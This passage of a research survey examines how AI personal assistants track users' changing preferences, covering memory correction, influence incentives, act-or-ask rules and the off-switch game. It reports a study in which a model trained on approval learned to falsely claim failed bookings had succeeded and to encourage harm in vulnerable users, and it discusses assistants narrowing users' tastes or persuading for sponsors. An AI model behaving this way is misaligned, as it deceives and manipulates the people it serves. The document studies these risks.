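Some scenarios also make the right answer look more certain than it is. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the benchmark treats this as evidence that the user has moved. A holiday in Arizona would explain it just as well. The broken leg raises a different problem because the injury is temporary. The cyclist may like cycling as much as ever and want to start again in three months, so the assistant should set the old routine aside for a while and keep the preference. Each scenario contains only one change, so *STALE* doesn't test whether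 an assistant restores the old routine at the right time.

### When the memory is right and the answer is still wrong

Sun and He (August 2026) studied open requests in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* and found that an assistant whose memory has been fully corrected can still answer from the old memory. In one test, they gave the assistant 120 *HorizonBench* questions about changed preferences, along with a memory that stated each change from the old value to the new. Its answers expressed the current preference only 30.8% of the time and the old one 29% of the time.

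One remedy is to have a second model check each draft answer for outdated statements before the user sees it. This works when the draft states the outdated fact. As the checker, GPT-5.5 caught 88% of outdated assumptions after direct questions and all of them after questions that took the old fact for granted. It caught only 38% after open requests, because the draft usually left the assumption unstated. For example, a draft itinerary can include a 9 p.m. flight without stating that the woman has nobody to put to bed, so there is no false statement for the checker to mark.

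Sun and He's system, StateAuditor, therefore also checks in the other direction, starting from what has changed in the person's life and checking whether the draft fits. For the woman, it would find that she now has a child, check whether the itinerary suits a parent, and rewrite it if not. A language model proposes each change and quotes the evidence for the old and new states. Ordinary code then confirms that each quotation comes from a single stored memory and that the new evidence is more recent. The code can't confirm that the evidence supports the change, so the system could still wrongly conclude from a scorpion that someone has moved.

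On the 400 *STALE* scenarios, the same drafts scored as follows:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Drafts without any checking | 39.5% |
| Earlier version of StateAuditor | 68.6% |
| StateAuditor with checked changes | 73.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the earlier version, which already checked drafts in both directions. The new step added 5.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.2), mainly on open requests and on questions worded as if the old fact were still true. Scores from a different company's judge model showed a similar gain. In the *HorizonBench* test, the full system raised the share of answers that fitted the current preference from 30.8% to 45.8%. A version without the new step reached 41.7%, and its difference from the full system could be due to chance. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the system did not significantly improve results.

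The full system also has a drawback for people whose lives haven't changed. In cases with no conflict, it rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly to add a question checking some fact about the user. Different judge models rated between 56% and 94% of these additions unnecessary. Where such questions would annoy people, Sun and He recommend a version that only makes repairs. It scores 72.3% and rewrites 3% of the answers that had no conflict. The full system also takes about five seconds longer per answer and costs roughly 11 US cents per question, which is a lot for a minor purchase but not for a decision about a lease.

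### When the newest record should not win

These repairs assume that the latest evidence shows what the person wants now. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, point out that two conflicting memories can both be right. They wrote 541 cases about 40 invented people. In some, a preference depends on the situation, such as being at work or at home. In others, a person repeatedly takes up and abandons a habit, such as a strict sleep schedule. In the rest, sources disagree and nothing shows which one to trust.

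Language models were more reliable at recognising conflicts between remembered facts than at adjusting their advice or asking a useful question about them. Automatic memory systems often made the task harder because they kept the basic facts but lost the context, dates and sources that explained why the facts differed. A fixed rule, such as always trusting the newest memory, is not enough in these cases.

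The woman's flights could easily become one of them. When her mother stays with the baby, she may be happy to take the cheap late flight again. If the assistant had replaced "late flights" with "early flights" after the birth, it would now make the opposite mistake. If it replaced the note again after this trip, the next booking would probably be wrong too. A note that she takes the cheapest flight unless she needs to be home for bedtime would cover both situations. It would also help connect a search for flights with her messages about the baby.

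## Assistants that influence the preferences they predict

When an assistant makes choices for its owner based on predictions of what she wants, it uses her reactions as data for its next predictions. Its newest records then mostly show how she responded to its choices. If experiencing the results also changes what she likes, a prediction can come true because the assistant acted on it.

### How accuracy can rise while tastes narrow

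Suppose the woman's travel assistant also picks her music each evening. At first she wants rock on 70% of evenings and jazz on 30%. Nothing in her records indicates which she will want on a given evening, so predicting rock every time is most accurate, and the assistant plays only rock. Suppose also that the share of evenings when she wants jazz falls by a third each month she hears none, but would rise by five percentage points a month, up to half, if she heard some every week.

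| Months | Rock only: evenings she wants jazz | Rock only: accuracy of predicting rock | Some jazz: evenings she wants jazz | Some jazz: accuracy of predicting rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 13% | 87% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 9% | 91% | 45% | 55% |
| 4 | 6% | 94% | 50% | 50% |

After four months the assistant correctly predicts her choice on 94% of evenings. It has learned nothing new about her, but her choices are easier to predict because she has lost interest in jazz. A company that compared the two versions by accuracy would choose the one that narrowed her tastes.

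A digital copy that isn't updated normally becomes less accurate as its records age, but if it acts on its predictions, it can become more accurate because its owner grows to resemble it. The survey tests of digital copies avoid this problem, since nobody acted on the copies' answers. But when an assistant is in daily use, it may score well because it modeled its owner's preferences accurately or because it changed them.

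The narrowing in this example is an accident, but an assistant rewarded for having its choices accepted would have a reason to cause it.

### A model in which preferences can change

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The standard model has a fixed reward function, which amounts to assuming that the user's preferences never change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

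- S, the possible states of the world, such as which flights the woman has booked.
- Θ, the possible states of the person, including anything that affects her judgement, such as tastes, beliefs and moods.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in state θ gives to action a when it moves the world from s to s′.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to the new world state s′ and the new personal state θ′.

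The last part allows an action to change the person as well as the world. In one example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing lets him return to his usual self. His usual self gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being shown the theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown more.

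Suppose the system's objective is to add up the points Bob gives at each step. The result depends on its *planning horizon*, the number of future steps the objective counts. (This is separate from the age of a copy's records.)

| Planning horizon | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him the theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

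Over H steps, converting him pays when

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) > 10 × H

which is true from three steps onwards. The system loses points once, when the original Bob objects, and then collects them from a Bob who approves.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every best way of pursuing it makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. This definition includes side effects. The music assistant has such an incentive even if its objective is only to be right each evening, because always playing rock is the most accurate choice and also changes her tastes.

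### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Someone has to decide which version of Bob should judge what the system does. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and the table shows what each would lead a system to do in three of their examples. In the second example, Diana is lying tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she would welcome nudges once she was energised. In the third, which is based on Parfit's would-be poet, Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, but he would dislike living as a poet.

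| Objective | Whose preferences count | Converts Bob? | Nudges Diana? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Final | The person's at the end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Initial | The person's at the start | No | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | No | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | No | No | No |
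| Myopic | The person's now, counting one step only | No | No | Yes |
| Privileged | Those of one version that somebody has chosen | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | No | No | No |

The real-time and final objectives permit unwanted influence because a system can score better by changing the preferences of the person who judges it. The final objective is more dangerous because it gives no weight to the original Bob's objection. Even if the system plans only one step ahead, it scores 100 points from Bob by converting him and only 10 by leaving him alone.

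Using initial preferences removes the reward for changing the judge, but it can trap people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and pull him back if he starts to lose interest. It will also keep Derek writing poetry long after he starts hating it. Using the preferences people would have developed without the system doesn't help Derek, because he would have kept his ambition. This approach also gives the system no reason to help people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

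A myopic system, which optimizes only for immediate reward, can still influence people's preferences when doing so raises that reward. Clickbait, for example, gets the click but later leaves the reader disillusioned. The privileged objective, which judges outcomes by the preferences of one chosen version of the person, works well if somebody picks the right version, but choosing that version is the problem it was supposed to solve.

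The two objectives that leave both Bob and Derek alone also leave Diana on the couch. Under the constrained objective, doing nothing is the only acceptable policy in most of the examples. ParetoUD allows influence, but only if every version of the person rates the policy at least as highly as doing nothing:

expected reward under R_θ with the system ≥ expected reward under R_θ with no action, for every θ

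Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making another version worse off. Any single version can block a policy by objecting, so the tired Diana can veto every nudge.

A snapshot that makes decisions is close to the initial objective, because it keeps acting on the preferences it recorded. An assistant that earns reward each time its owner accepts a suggestion is closer to the real-time objective. Carroll and colleagues also place recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning under the real-time objective. They compare the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to the final objective, because people rate a reply after reading it.

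Another of their examples, a cooking game, resembles the jazz case. A player can carry onions to the pot or deliver finished soups, and comes to like whichever job they do. The player's liking for onions is measured from 0 to 1, and each onion carried moves it halfway to 1, so a player who starts at 0 reaches 0.5 after one onion and 0.875 after three. A robot partner that serves the player's initial taste therefore gains by keeping onions out of reach, even when carrying one would raise the team's score. A robot that serves the player's current taste may instead block the plates until the player learns to like onions. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so a player who likes onions has more chances to be pleased.

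### Long and short planning horizons

A longer planning horizon makes it possible to influence people in ways that take many steps, and it leaves more time for later reward to make up for the reward lost early on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified case in which a person can change only once and never change back. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, a system with the real-time objective will always influence the person once its planning horizon is long enough.

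However, shortening the planning horizon does not reliably prevent unwanted influence. The music assistant narrows the woman's tastes while planning only one evening ahead. A longer horizon can remove some unwanted influence by taking its later drawbacks into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also be able to learn how to make viewing habit-forming.

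### Objections and later work

A defender of the real-time objective could accept the result for Bob. If his ratings are correct, he loses 100 points once and gains 100 at every later step, so conversion may be better for him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes both versions of Bob use the same scale, a problem that also affects Pettigrew's weighted selves. The defender might add that the original Bob should have rated a lasting conversion much lower than −100. But then the converted Bob could raise his own ratings, and the two would keep responding to each other with more extreme numbers.

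Another objection is that the new model is unnecessary, because an ordinary model could treat the person's preferences as part of the state of the world. Carroll and colleagues answer that someone would still have to specify which version of the person judges each action.

The model assumes that the system has an accurate account of how its actions affect people's preferences, which nobody has in practice. It also needs a neutral "do nothing" option, but silence isn't obviously neutral for an assistant that has picked the music for a year. Nor can the model directly represent a wish to be changed, such as the woman's hope that she will come to love classical music.

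In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces this kind of behaviour. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users asked it to make bookings, such as flights, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users discussed personal problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

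A company that checked average satisfaction, or a random sample of conversations, could easily miss this manipulation. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Language models played all the users, and the researchers designed some of them to be easy to exploit. The experiments show that training can lead a model to act on an incentive to influence users, but not how often this happens with real users.

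Other researchers have asked which changes a system should be allowed to cause. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the dynamic reward model and argue that developers should govern how a system affects people's preferences over time, instead of trying to satisfy their current preferences. They want people to endorse the changes on reflection, with limits on manipulation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) deliberately influences people to express their preferences in the form a learning algorithm assumes. Records made this way may be easier to learn from, but a change in them could mean only that someone has learned a new way of answering.

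### Does personalised advice change people's choices?

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. Real market data supported several rankings. The researchers assigned the AI a ranking to argue for, regardless of what the participant thought. With the same evidence and recommendation, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking when the AI fitted its arguments to their circumstances and values, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on rankings.

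People who received the tailored arguments said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. If the woman's assistant steered her in this way, her satisfaction ratings might not show it.

Other experiments suggest that tailoring adds less. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people made decisions in a fictional scenario about which they had no prior knowledge or opinions. An AI assistant persuaded them more than an expert did, even without personalisation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which personalising political arguments had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy.

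Akbulut and colleagues also ran a longer trial, in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. The chatbot used memories of earlier conversations, answers to an intake survey, or no personal information. How close people felt to it, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation somewhat affected how people sought advice and what they disclosed. Using the chatbot could also affect how willing people said they were to ask other humans for advice. Daily use alone may therefore allow an assistant to influence its owner, even if its memory of her is deleted.

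An assistant's influence can also serve someone other than its owner. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shopping assistants steered people towards sponsored products. When the researchers labelled the sponsored products and warned people that the assistant would promote some products, persuasion succeeded 55.5% of the time, only slightly less than without the warning. People exposed to active persuasion valued what they had picked at least as much as people who were not. As with the converted Bob, their approval afterwards is poor evidence that the influence was harmless.

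These experiments measured choices and attitudes within a single session or over five days. They show that an assistant can change what someone picks, which is easier than changing what that person will like next year.

### Does an agent narrow one person's choices?

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared people's choices with those an AI agent made for them. Their first study used old data from 1,000 American Facebook users. For each user, GPT-4o made 50 choices between two pages the user already followed, and the researchers compared these with random picks from the same pairs. A personalised agent reduced one measure of variety, how evenly the picks were spread across categories such as music and sport, by 0.31 standard deviations, and a generic agent reduced it by 0.21.

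The second study made a fairer comparison, because 348 people chose films, books and podcasts for themselves from lists of 150. The personalised agent worked from a short summary of the person's ChatGPT history. Its picks were spread as evenly across categories as the person's own, but the items were slightly more similar to one another (by 0.18 standard deviations). The generic agent's picks were more varied than the person's on both measures. Personalisation therefore seems to narrow one person's choices, though the effect in this study was small.

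The agents' choices narrowed further when the agents picked one item at a time or relied on the person's past choices in the same field, such as films. Both conditions are common in daily life, where an assistant books one trip at a time based on previous bookings.

An accurate agent tends to reduce variety because always making a person's usual choice is right more often than keeping their usual mix, as with the woman's dinner invitations. If a listener wants rock on 70% of evenings and jazz on the rest, an agent that always plays rock is right 70% of the time, while one that plays jazz on a random 30% of evenings is right only 58% of the time. Matz and colleagues suggest letting users control how much an agent explores, which in this example could lower accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points.

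Some participants saw the lists in an order personalised by AI, while others saw a generic AI order or a random one. All could pick anything, and the order made no significant difference to how varied their choices were. An assistant that sorts the options but leaves the final choice to its owner may therefore narrow her choices less than one that decides for her.

None of this shows that people's tastes narrowed. Matz and colleagues tested the first half of the loop, in which an agent makes narrower choices. The participants did not have to live with the agents' picks, and the researchers did not measure their tastes again later. To test whether an agent's choices then narrow people's tastes, researchers would have to let agents choose for some people for several months and then see what those people picked for themselves.

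### Telling teaching from manipulation

A good music teacher also changes what a pupil likes, perhaps more than any assistant would, so the amount of change can't separate welcome influence from unwelcome influence. The ratings alone can't separate them either. Carroll and colleagues gave Bob and Diana exactly the same ratings, so any rule that uses only those numbers must treat conspiracy theories and exercise alike.

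Asking for approval beforehand would protect Bob, but it would also block Diana's nudges. Asking afterwards would approve both. A better test would also consider what the person has asked to become, how the influence works, and what she thinks once she knows the alternative. For the music assistant, it could go as follows:

1. The company randomly gives some users a mixture of music and others only what the assistant predicts they want. After a few months, everyone chooses freely. The difference between the groups measures the influence.
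2. It tells users what the assistant did, why, and who benefited, and lets them try the music it left out.
3. Some weeks later, it asks whether they want the assistant to continue, and makes it easy to reverse the change.

Teaching usually passes the test, because the pupil asked for it, knows how it works and can stop. The rock-only assistant would probably fail with someone who tried jazz again and found she had missed it. In the shopping experiment, the researchers did something similar to the second step. They told participants which products were sponsored, then let them reconsider whether to keep their choice or take cash.

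The delay in the third step matters because a person may judge advice differently after living with its results. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that asks users to judge an AI conversation again after an event in their lives that may be related to it. They caution that the conversation may not have caused the event.

Even this test can go wrong, because the converted Bob might learn everything the system did and still be grateful. His approval shouldn't count for much unless his earlier self had agreed to the aim. The random comparison measures only an average. It could show that most people who hear only rock lose a taste for jazz they would otherwise have developed, but the company would have to play the woman some jazz to find out whether she is one of them.

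## When an assistant should act on its prediction and when it should ask

An assistant that is unsure what its owner wants can ask her, but every question takes some of her time, and an assistant that asks about everything saves her no work. Suppose p is the probability that its prediction is right, L is the loss to her if it acts on a wrong one, and c is the cost of a question. Acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, so the assistant should ask when

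(1 − p) × L > c

The assistant should act without asking only when p, the probability that its prediction is right, is above 1 − c/L. Here c is the burden of asking the person and L is the harm a mistake would cause. With c set at 1, the threshold rises as L increases.

| Decision | Loss if wrong (L) | Act without asking when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Evening playlist | 2 | 0.50 |
| Restaurant | 5 | 0.80 |
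| Hotel | 100 | 0.99 |

The assistant can choose a playlist without asking as long as its prediction is more likely right than wrong. For a hotel, it should ask even when the probability of being right, p, is 0.98, because the expected loss is still 2. For a restaurant, the decision depends on the age of the records. If they are fresh and p is 0.9, the expected loss is 0.5 and the assistant should book. If p has fallen to 0.7 two years later, the expected loss is 1.5 and it should ask.

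In a passage that *SpecEval* (2025) quotes, OpenAI similarly instructs its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the user's time. The models should take particular care with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an ex a text meant for a spouse. A model can replace a trivial question with a stated assumption that the user can correct.

The formula assumes that the owner's answer is always right. If it is right with probability a, a question still leaves an expected loss of (1 − a) × L, so asking is worthwhile only when

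(a − p) × L > c

For tonight's restaurant, a is close to 1. For a three-year lease, the woman has to forecast her own tastes, and projection bias may make her forecast no better than the copy's. If so, asking what she will want gains nothing, though asking whether she plans to have a child might still improve the prediction.

### Does a model's confidence fall when it is wrong?

The rule works only if the assistant has a good estimate of p. If it books hotels whenever its confidence is 99%, but is right only 90% of the time, each booking has an expected loss of 10, compared with a loss of 1 for asking.

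*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the likes and dislikes that readers of a Luxembourgish news site gave to other people's comments. Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, predicted a reader's next reaction from their earlier ones. Its confidence was the probability it assigned to its answer. For comparison, the researchers also predicted each reaction from the reader's past share of likes.

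| Method | Right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Model as released | 53.6% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Model fine-tuned on other readers | 75.8% | 0.78 | 0.66 |

About 61% of all reactions were likes, so predicting a like every time would probably have beaten the first two methods. The released model was almost as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was nearly useless for deciding when to ask. Fine-tuning on data from 3,247 other readers reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.20 to 0.006. The fine-tuned model was still wrong about a quarter of the time, but an assistant could use its confidence to decide whether to act or ask. These results cover one family of small models on one website, and this kind of training needs data from many other people who have faced similar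 choices.

Park and colleagues got well-calibrated probabilities without such training, using a much stronger model on survey questions. Other results are less encouraging. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), models' average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 in every condition, though the study tested whether the recommended items existed, not whether the user would like them. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language models predicted real users' reactions to personalised research reports no better than always guessing the more common outcome. A model that explicitly represents its uncertainty about each user may do better. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), this approach cut calibration error from 0.084 to 0.027 on one dataset,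 but on another the benefit disappeared when the model had more examples per user.

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule for when a digital copy should answer for a person and when it should ask them, using 88 crowd workers. Each worker gave some background facts and answered three surveys, and a copy running on GPT-4o then predicted their answers to 43 new questions. The copy answered for the worker when its confidence was above 75%, which happened 51% of the time, and otherwise left the question to them. To check the copy, the workers also answered the questions it had answered for them, before seeing its answers.

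On a seven-point scale, the copy was off by an average of 0.97 points on the questions it took over and 1.22 on all questions. That implies an average error of about 1.48 on the questions it left to the workers, so its confidence was somewhat informative. The researchers chose the 75% threshold because it worked well in their own trials, so the result may slightly overstate the copy's accuracy. Using that threshold also assumes that every mistake is four times as bad as asking a question. That ratio may suit a survey but is far too low for booking a hotel. Only 5.7% of the workers said they fully trusted the system.

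A real assistant would need a similar check. If it asks only when it is unsure, it won't learn about its confident mistakes unless the owner happens to notice them. It could detect some of these mistakes by also asking about a small random sample of the decisions it is confident about.

### Do models ask when they should?

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) sorts stored preferences into three states. A preference is established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence for it is partial or ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has overridden it. People read 500 dialogues and chose between replies that acted on the old preference, asked for information, checked whether the preference still held, offered options or adjusted to the new evidence. The researchers used these choices to define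 suitable replies for each state, then tested eight models.

| State of the preference | People who chose simply acting on it | Models that picked a suitable reply from four | Models that wrote a suitable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 90.3% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 83.5% | 47.9% |

Guessing would score 50% in the third column, because two of the four replies were suitable. The models could usually recognise a suitable reply, and when told which kind to write, they produced it 95% of the time. When not told, they mostly acted on the old preference. Instructions and worked examples made them more cautious in general, including about established preferences. Training open models worked better. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of suitable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%, and a method that also trained the model's internal choice of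 strategy raised it to 65.5%.

However, the people choosing the replies were judging someone else's conversation. They didn't have to answer the questions or deal with a wrong booking, so their choices are weak evidence of how many questions an owner would tolerate.

Models also ask too little when they start with no information about a user. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) let 21 models ask simulated users up to five questions before answering. The models asked 1.42 questions on average, and 29% of their personalised answers suited the user less well than a generic answer.

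*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that estimates the value of asking a question. It keeps several weighted guesses about what the user wants. For each possible question, it simulates the user's answers, updates the weights and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if the value of asking, after subtracting the burden of asking, is higher than the value of acting now. This improves on the simple rule because a question has no value unless some answer would change the action. If only middle seats are left on a flight, the assistant has no reason to ask the woman whether she prefers the aisle or the window.

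In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences when it had examples of what users liked. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR did about as well as a system that always asked, while asking about one eleventh as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, it asked less when users could easily correct it afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased. Language models played the users in both tests, so neither test measured real people's patience.

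Some uncertainty will remain however much an assistant asks. In *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?*, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish an assistant that lacks information from one whose owner has no fixed preference. They suggest that when the owner has no fixed preference, the assistant should stop looking for a single favourite and perhaps rotate among acceptable options, but they have not tested this. Timing matters too. Asking the woman who accepts four dinner invitations out of five whether she likes dinners in general won't help much, but asking her on the evening itself will, because by then she knows how tired she is.

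### Guardian Angels

In the essay *Guardian Angels* (2025, revised June 2026), Gwern Branwen argues that ordinary chatbots make poor personal assistants because one fixed personality serves everyone and corrections don't change the underlying model. Gwern proposes a "guardian angel", a model trained to emulate one person that would keep training on that person's messages, documents and corrections. Several separately trained versions would run together, and the system would treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. When unsure, it would ask the person, then train on the answer so that it didn't have to ask again.

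Gwern thinks it is easier to keep a copy aligned with one person than to keep an AI system aligned with humanity indefinitely, which nobody knows how to do. The owner can correct her copy, so its drift from her values only has to be slow and subtle enough not to matter much within her lifetime. Gwern expects this to allow more than 99% autonomy, though not 100%. The copy would ask questions often at first, and later only a few difficult ones a day. It should never stop asking entirely, because Gwern regards a copy that never asks as untrustworthy.

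The argument is strong when preferences change gradually. At the illustrative stability of 0.95 a year used earlier, a perfect copy that its owner updated fully every week would maintain a correlation of at least about 0.999 with her current preferences. If the copy made 300 decisions a day with 99% autonomy, it would ask her three questions a day, which would be a small burden.

But at three questions a day, a copy that relied on 1,000 separate preferences would take about 11 months to check each of them once. Some answers would help to predict others, but Ahn and colleagues found that most of what distinguishes people's answers is specific to the question. Preferences can also change suddenly. The woman's taste in flights might change within days of the birth, and the copy would have to work out from her messages that it should now ask about flights. The essay is a proposal, and a prototype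 to be trained on Gwern's own writing is still being planned.

### The game behind the proposal

Gwern bases the argument on *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a framework that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a system works out what someone wants by watching them act. The cooperative version is a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward:

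R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, so the robot benefits from learning it and the person from teaching it, even if they must give up something to do so.

In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.55. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.1, instead of one of each, worth 1.0. But a robot that sees two paperclips will probably make 90 more, worth 49.5, although 50 of each would be worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.1 now to gain 0.5 later.

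*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that a person can switch off. The robot has a reason to allow this if it is unsure what the person wants and the person chooses reasonably well, because the person's decision then gives it useful information.

In the original game, θ is fixed, so the person's preferences can't drift and the robot can't change them. Carroll and colleagues later added both possibilities. The argument for asking also depends on the person being available and giving informative answers.

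### Owners who are absent, inattentive or influenced

An assistant can't ask a patient who is unconscious, or a traveller who is asleep when a fare expires at midnight. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show how much being able to ask can matter when some mistakes are irreparable. In the worst case, a system that can consult a mentor must either keep asking at a steady rate or be nearly certain to make such a mistake. If the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn, the rate of asking can safely fall towards zero, but the proof assumes that it never changes how it chooses. That assumption fails if an owner's preferences drift, which supports Gwern's view that an assistant should never stop asking.

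*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a simple approach in which the system acts in situations similar to ones it has already asked about and asks in unfamiliar ones. This could fail after the woman's baby is born, because her request for a Thursday flight to Berlin would look just like last year's unless the assistant treated the baby as part of the situation.

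Asking doesn't help if the woman approves every suggestion without reading it. Her answer is then right only when the prediction was already right, so a equals p and the question wastes her time. Asking too often makes careless approval more likely, so Gwern wants the copy to ask only difficult, informative questions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less reason to let a person switch it off if it is too certain what they want and knows that they choose irrationally. An assistant that learns to discount careless answers could similarly mistake a real change of mind for carelessness.

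If the assistant has already influenced its owner, frequent questions can reinforce that influence. After months of hearing only rock, she may sincerely ask for more, and training on her answer makes the assistant more confident that she prefers it. Gwern's rules forbid designing a copy to manipulate its owner and treat the time she spends on it as a drawback. These rules remove a commercial motive for influence, but her taste could narrow even without that motive.

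Gwern's proposal works best for an owner who is easy to reach, reads the questions, and changes gradually for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

### Static and dynamic alignment

A system with *static alignment* serves what the user wanted when developers trained it, while one with *dynamic alignment* serves what she wants now. The two behave identically at first and diverge as her preferences change. A guardian angel is meant to be dynamic, but a snapshot is static whether or not anyone intended that.

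Under static alignment, the woman's assistant keeps pursuing her old preferences after they change. It could also have a reason to keep her as she was, for example by hiding information that might change her mind. But the assistant doesn't need to monitor her, and a fraudster would have a harder time redirecting it. It can also hold her to a commitment, as Parfit's Russian socialist wanted his wife to hold him to his.

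Under dynamic alignment, an assistant follows a user's current wishes, so it needs continual access to her life, including her messages and perhaps her location or health data. Those records would be valuable to a thief. The assistant also has to decide which wish to follow when her current wishes conflict, as when she has resolved to swim before work but wants to stay in bed when the alarm goes off. The assistant may also have an influence incentive, meaning that it gains by steering her towards wishes that are easier to satisfy.

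A person could reasonably want her assistant to follow her changing preferences in some areas and fixed rules in others. Following her current preferences (dynamic alignment) suits music and food, where tastes change and mistakes do little harm. For a spending limit or an instruction about medical treatment, she might prefer a static rule that she can change only after a waiting period or with the agreement of someone she trusts.

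### Practical rules

Five rules follow from the evidence and the act-or-ask calculation. None of the tests in the table followed real owners over months of use.

| Rule | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Date every stored preference | Reasoned | Memory systems that lost dates and context made conflicts harder to resolve |
| Recheck after life events | Tested with invented users | CUPMem, which does this, greatly improved a small model's score on *STALE* |
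| Let a present statement override the copy | Partly tested, with simulated users | Two models did better on *HorizonBench* when the user stated the change outright |
| Keep actions reversible | Partly tested, with simulated users | REVOIR needed fewer clarifications when users could correct its answers |
| Set an expiry date on delegated authority | Reasoned | No direct test |

If a preference is stored with its date, the assistant can lower p as the preference ages. Age isn't a reason to delete the preference, since Koren's film predictions were best when old ratings kept their full weight.

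Rechecking everything after every event would waste the owner's time. Suppose an event adds an 8% chance that a preference is out of date, which is roughly the rate of large moves in the human study behind *HorizonBench*. The event alone then justifies a question only if 0.08 × L is greater than 1, which means L must be above 12.5. The hotel meets that threshold, but the restaurant does not. A birth probably changes more than a new exercise class does, so it would justify more questions.

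The assistant should follow what the woman says now when it makes a booking, unless she has asked it in advance to hold her to an earlier decision. It need not replace her stored preference, though, as with the late flight she takes when her mother is staying. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) asks models to make a similar judgement about whether to ignore a past preference, partly keep it or let it dominate.

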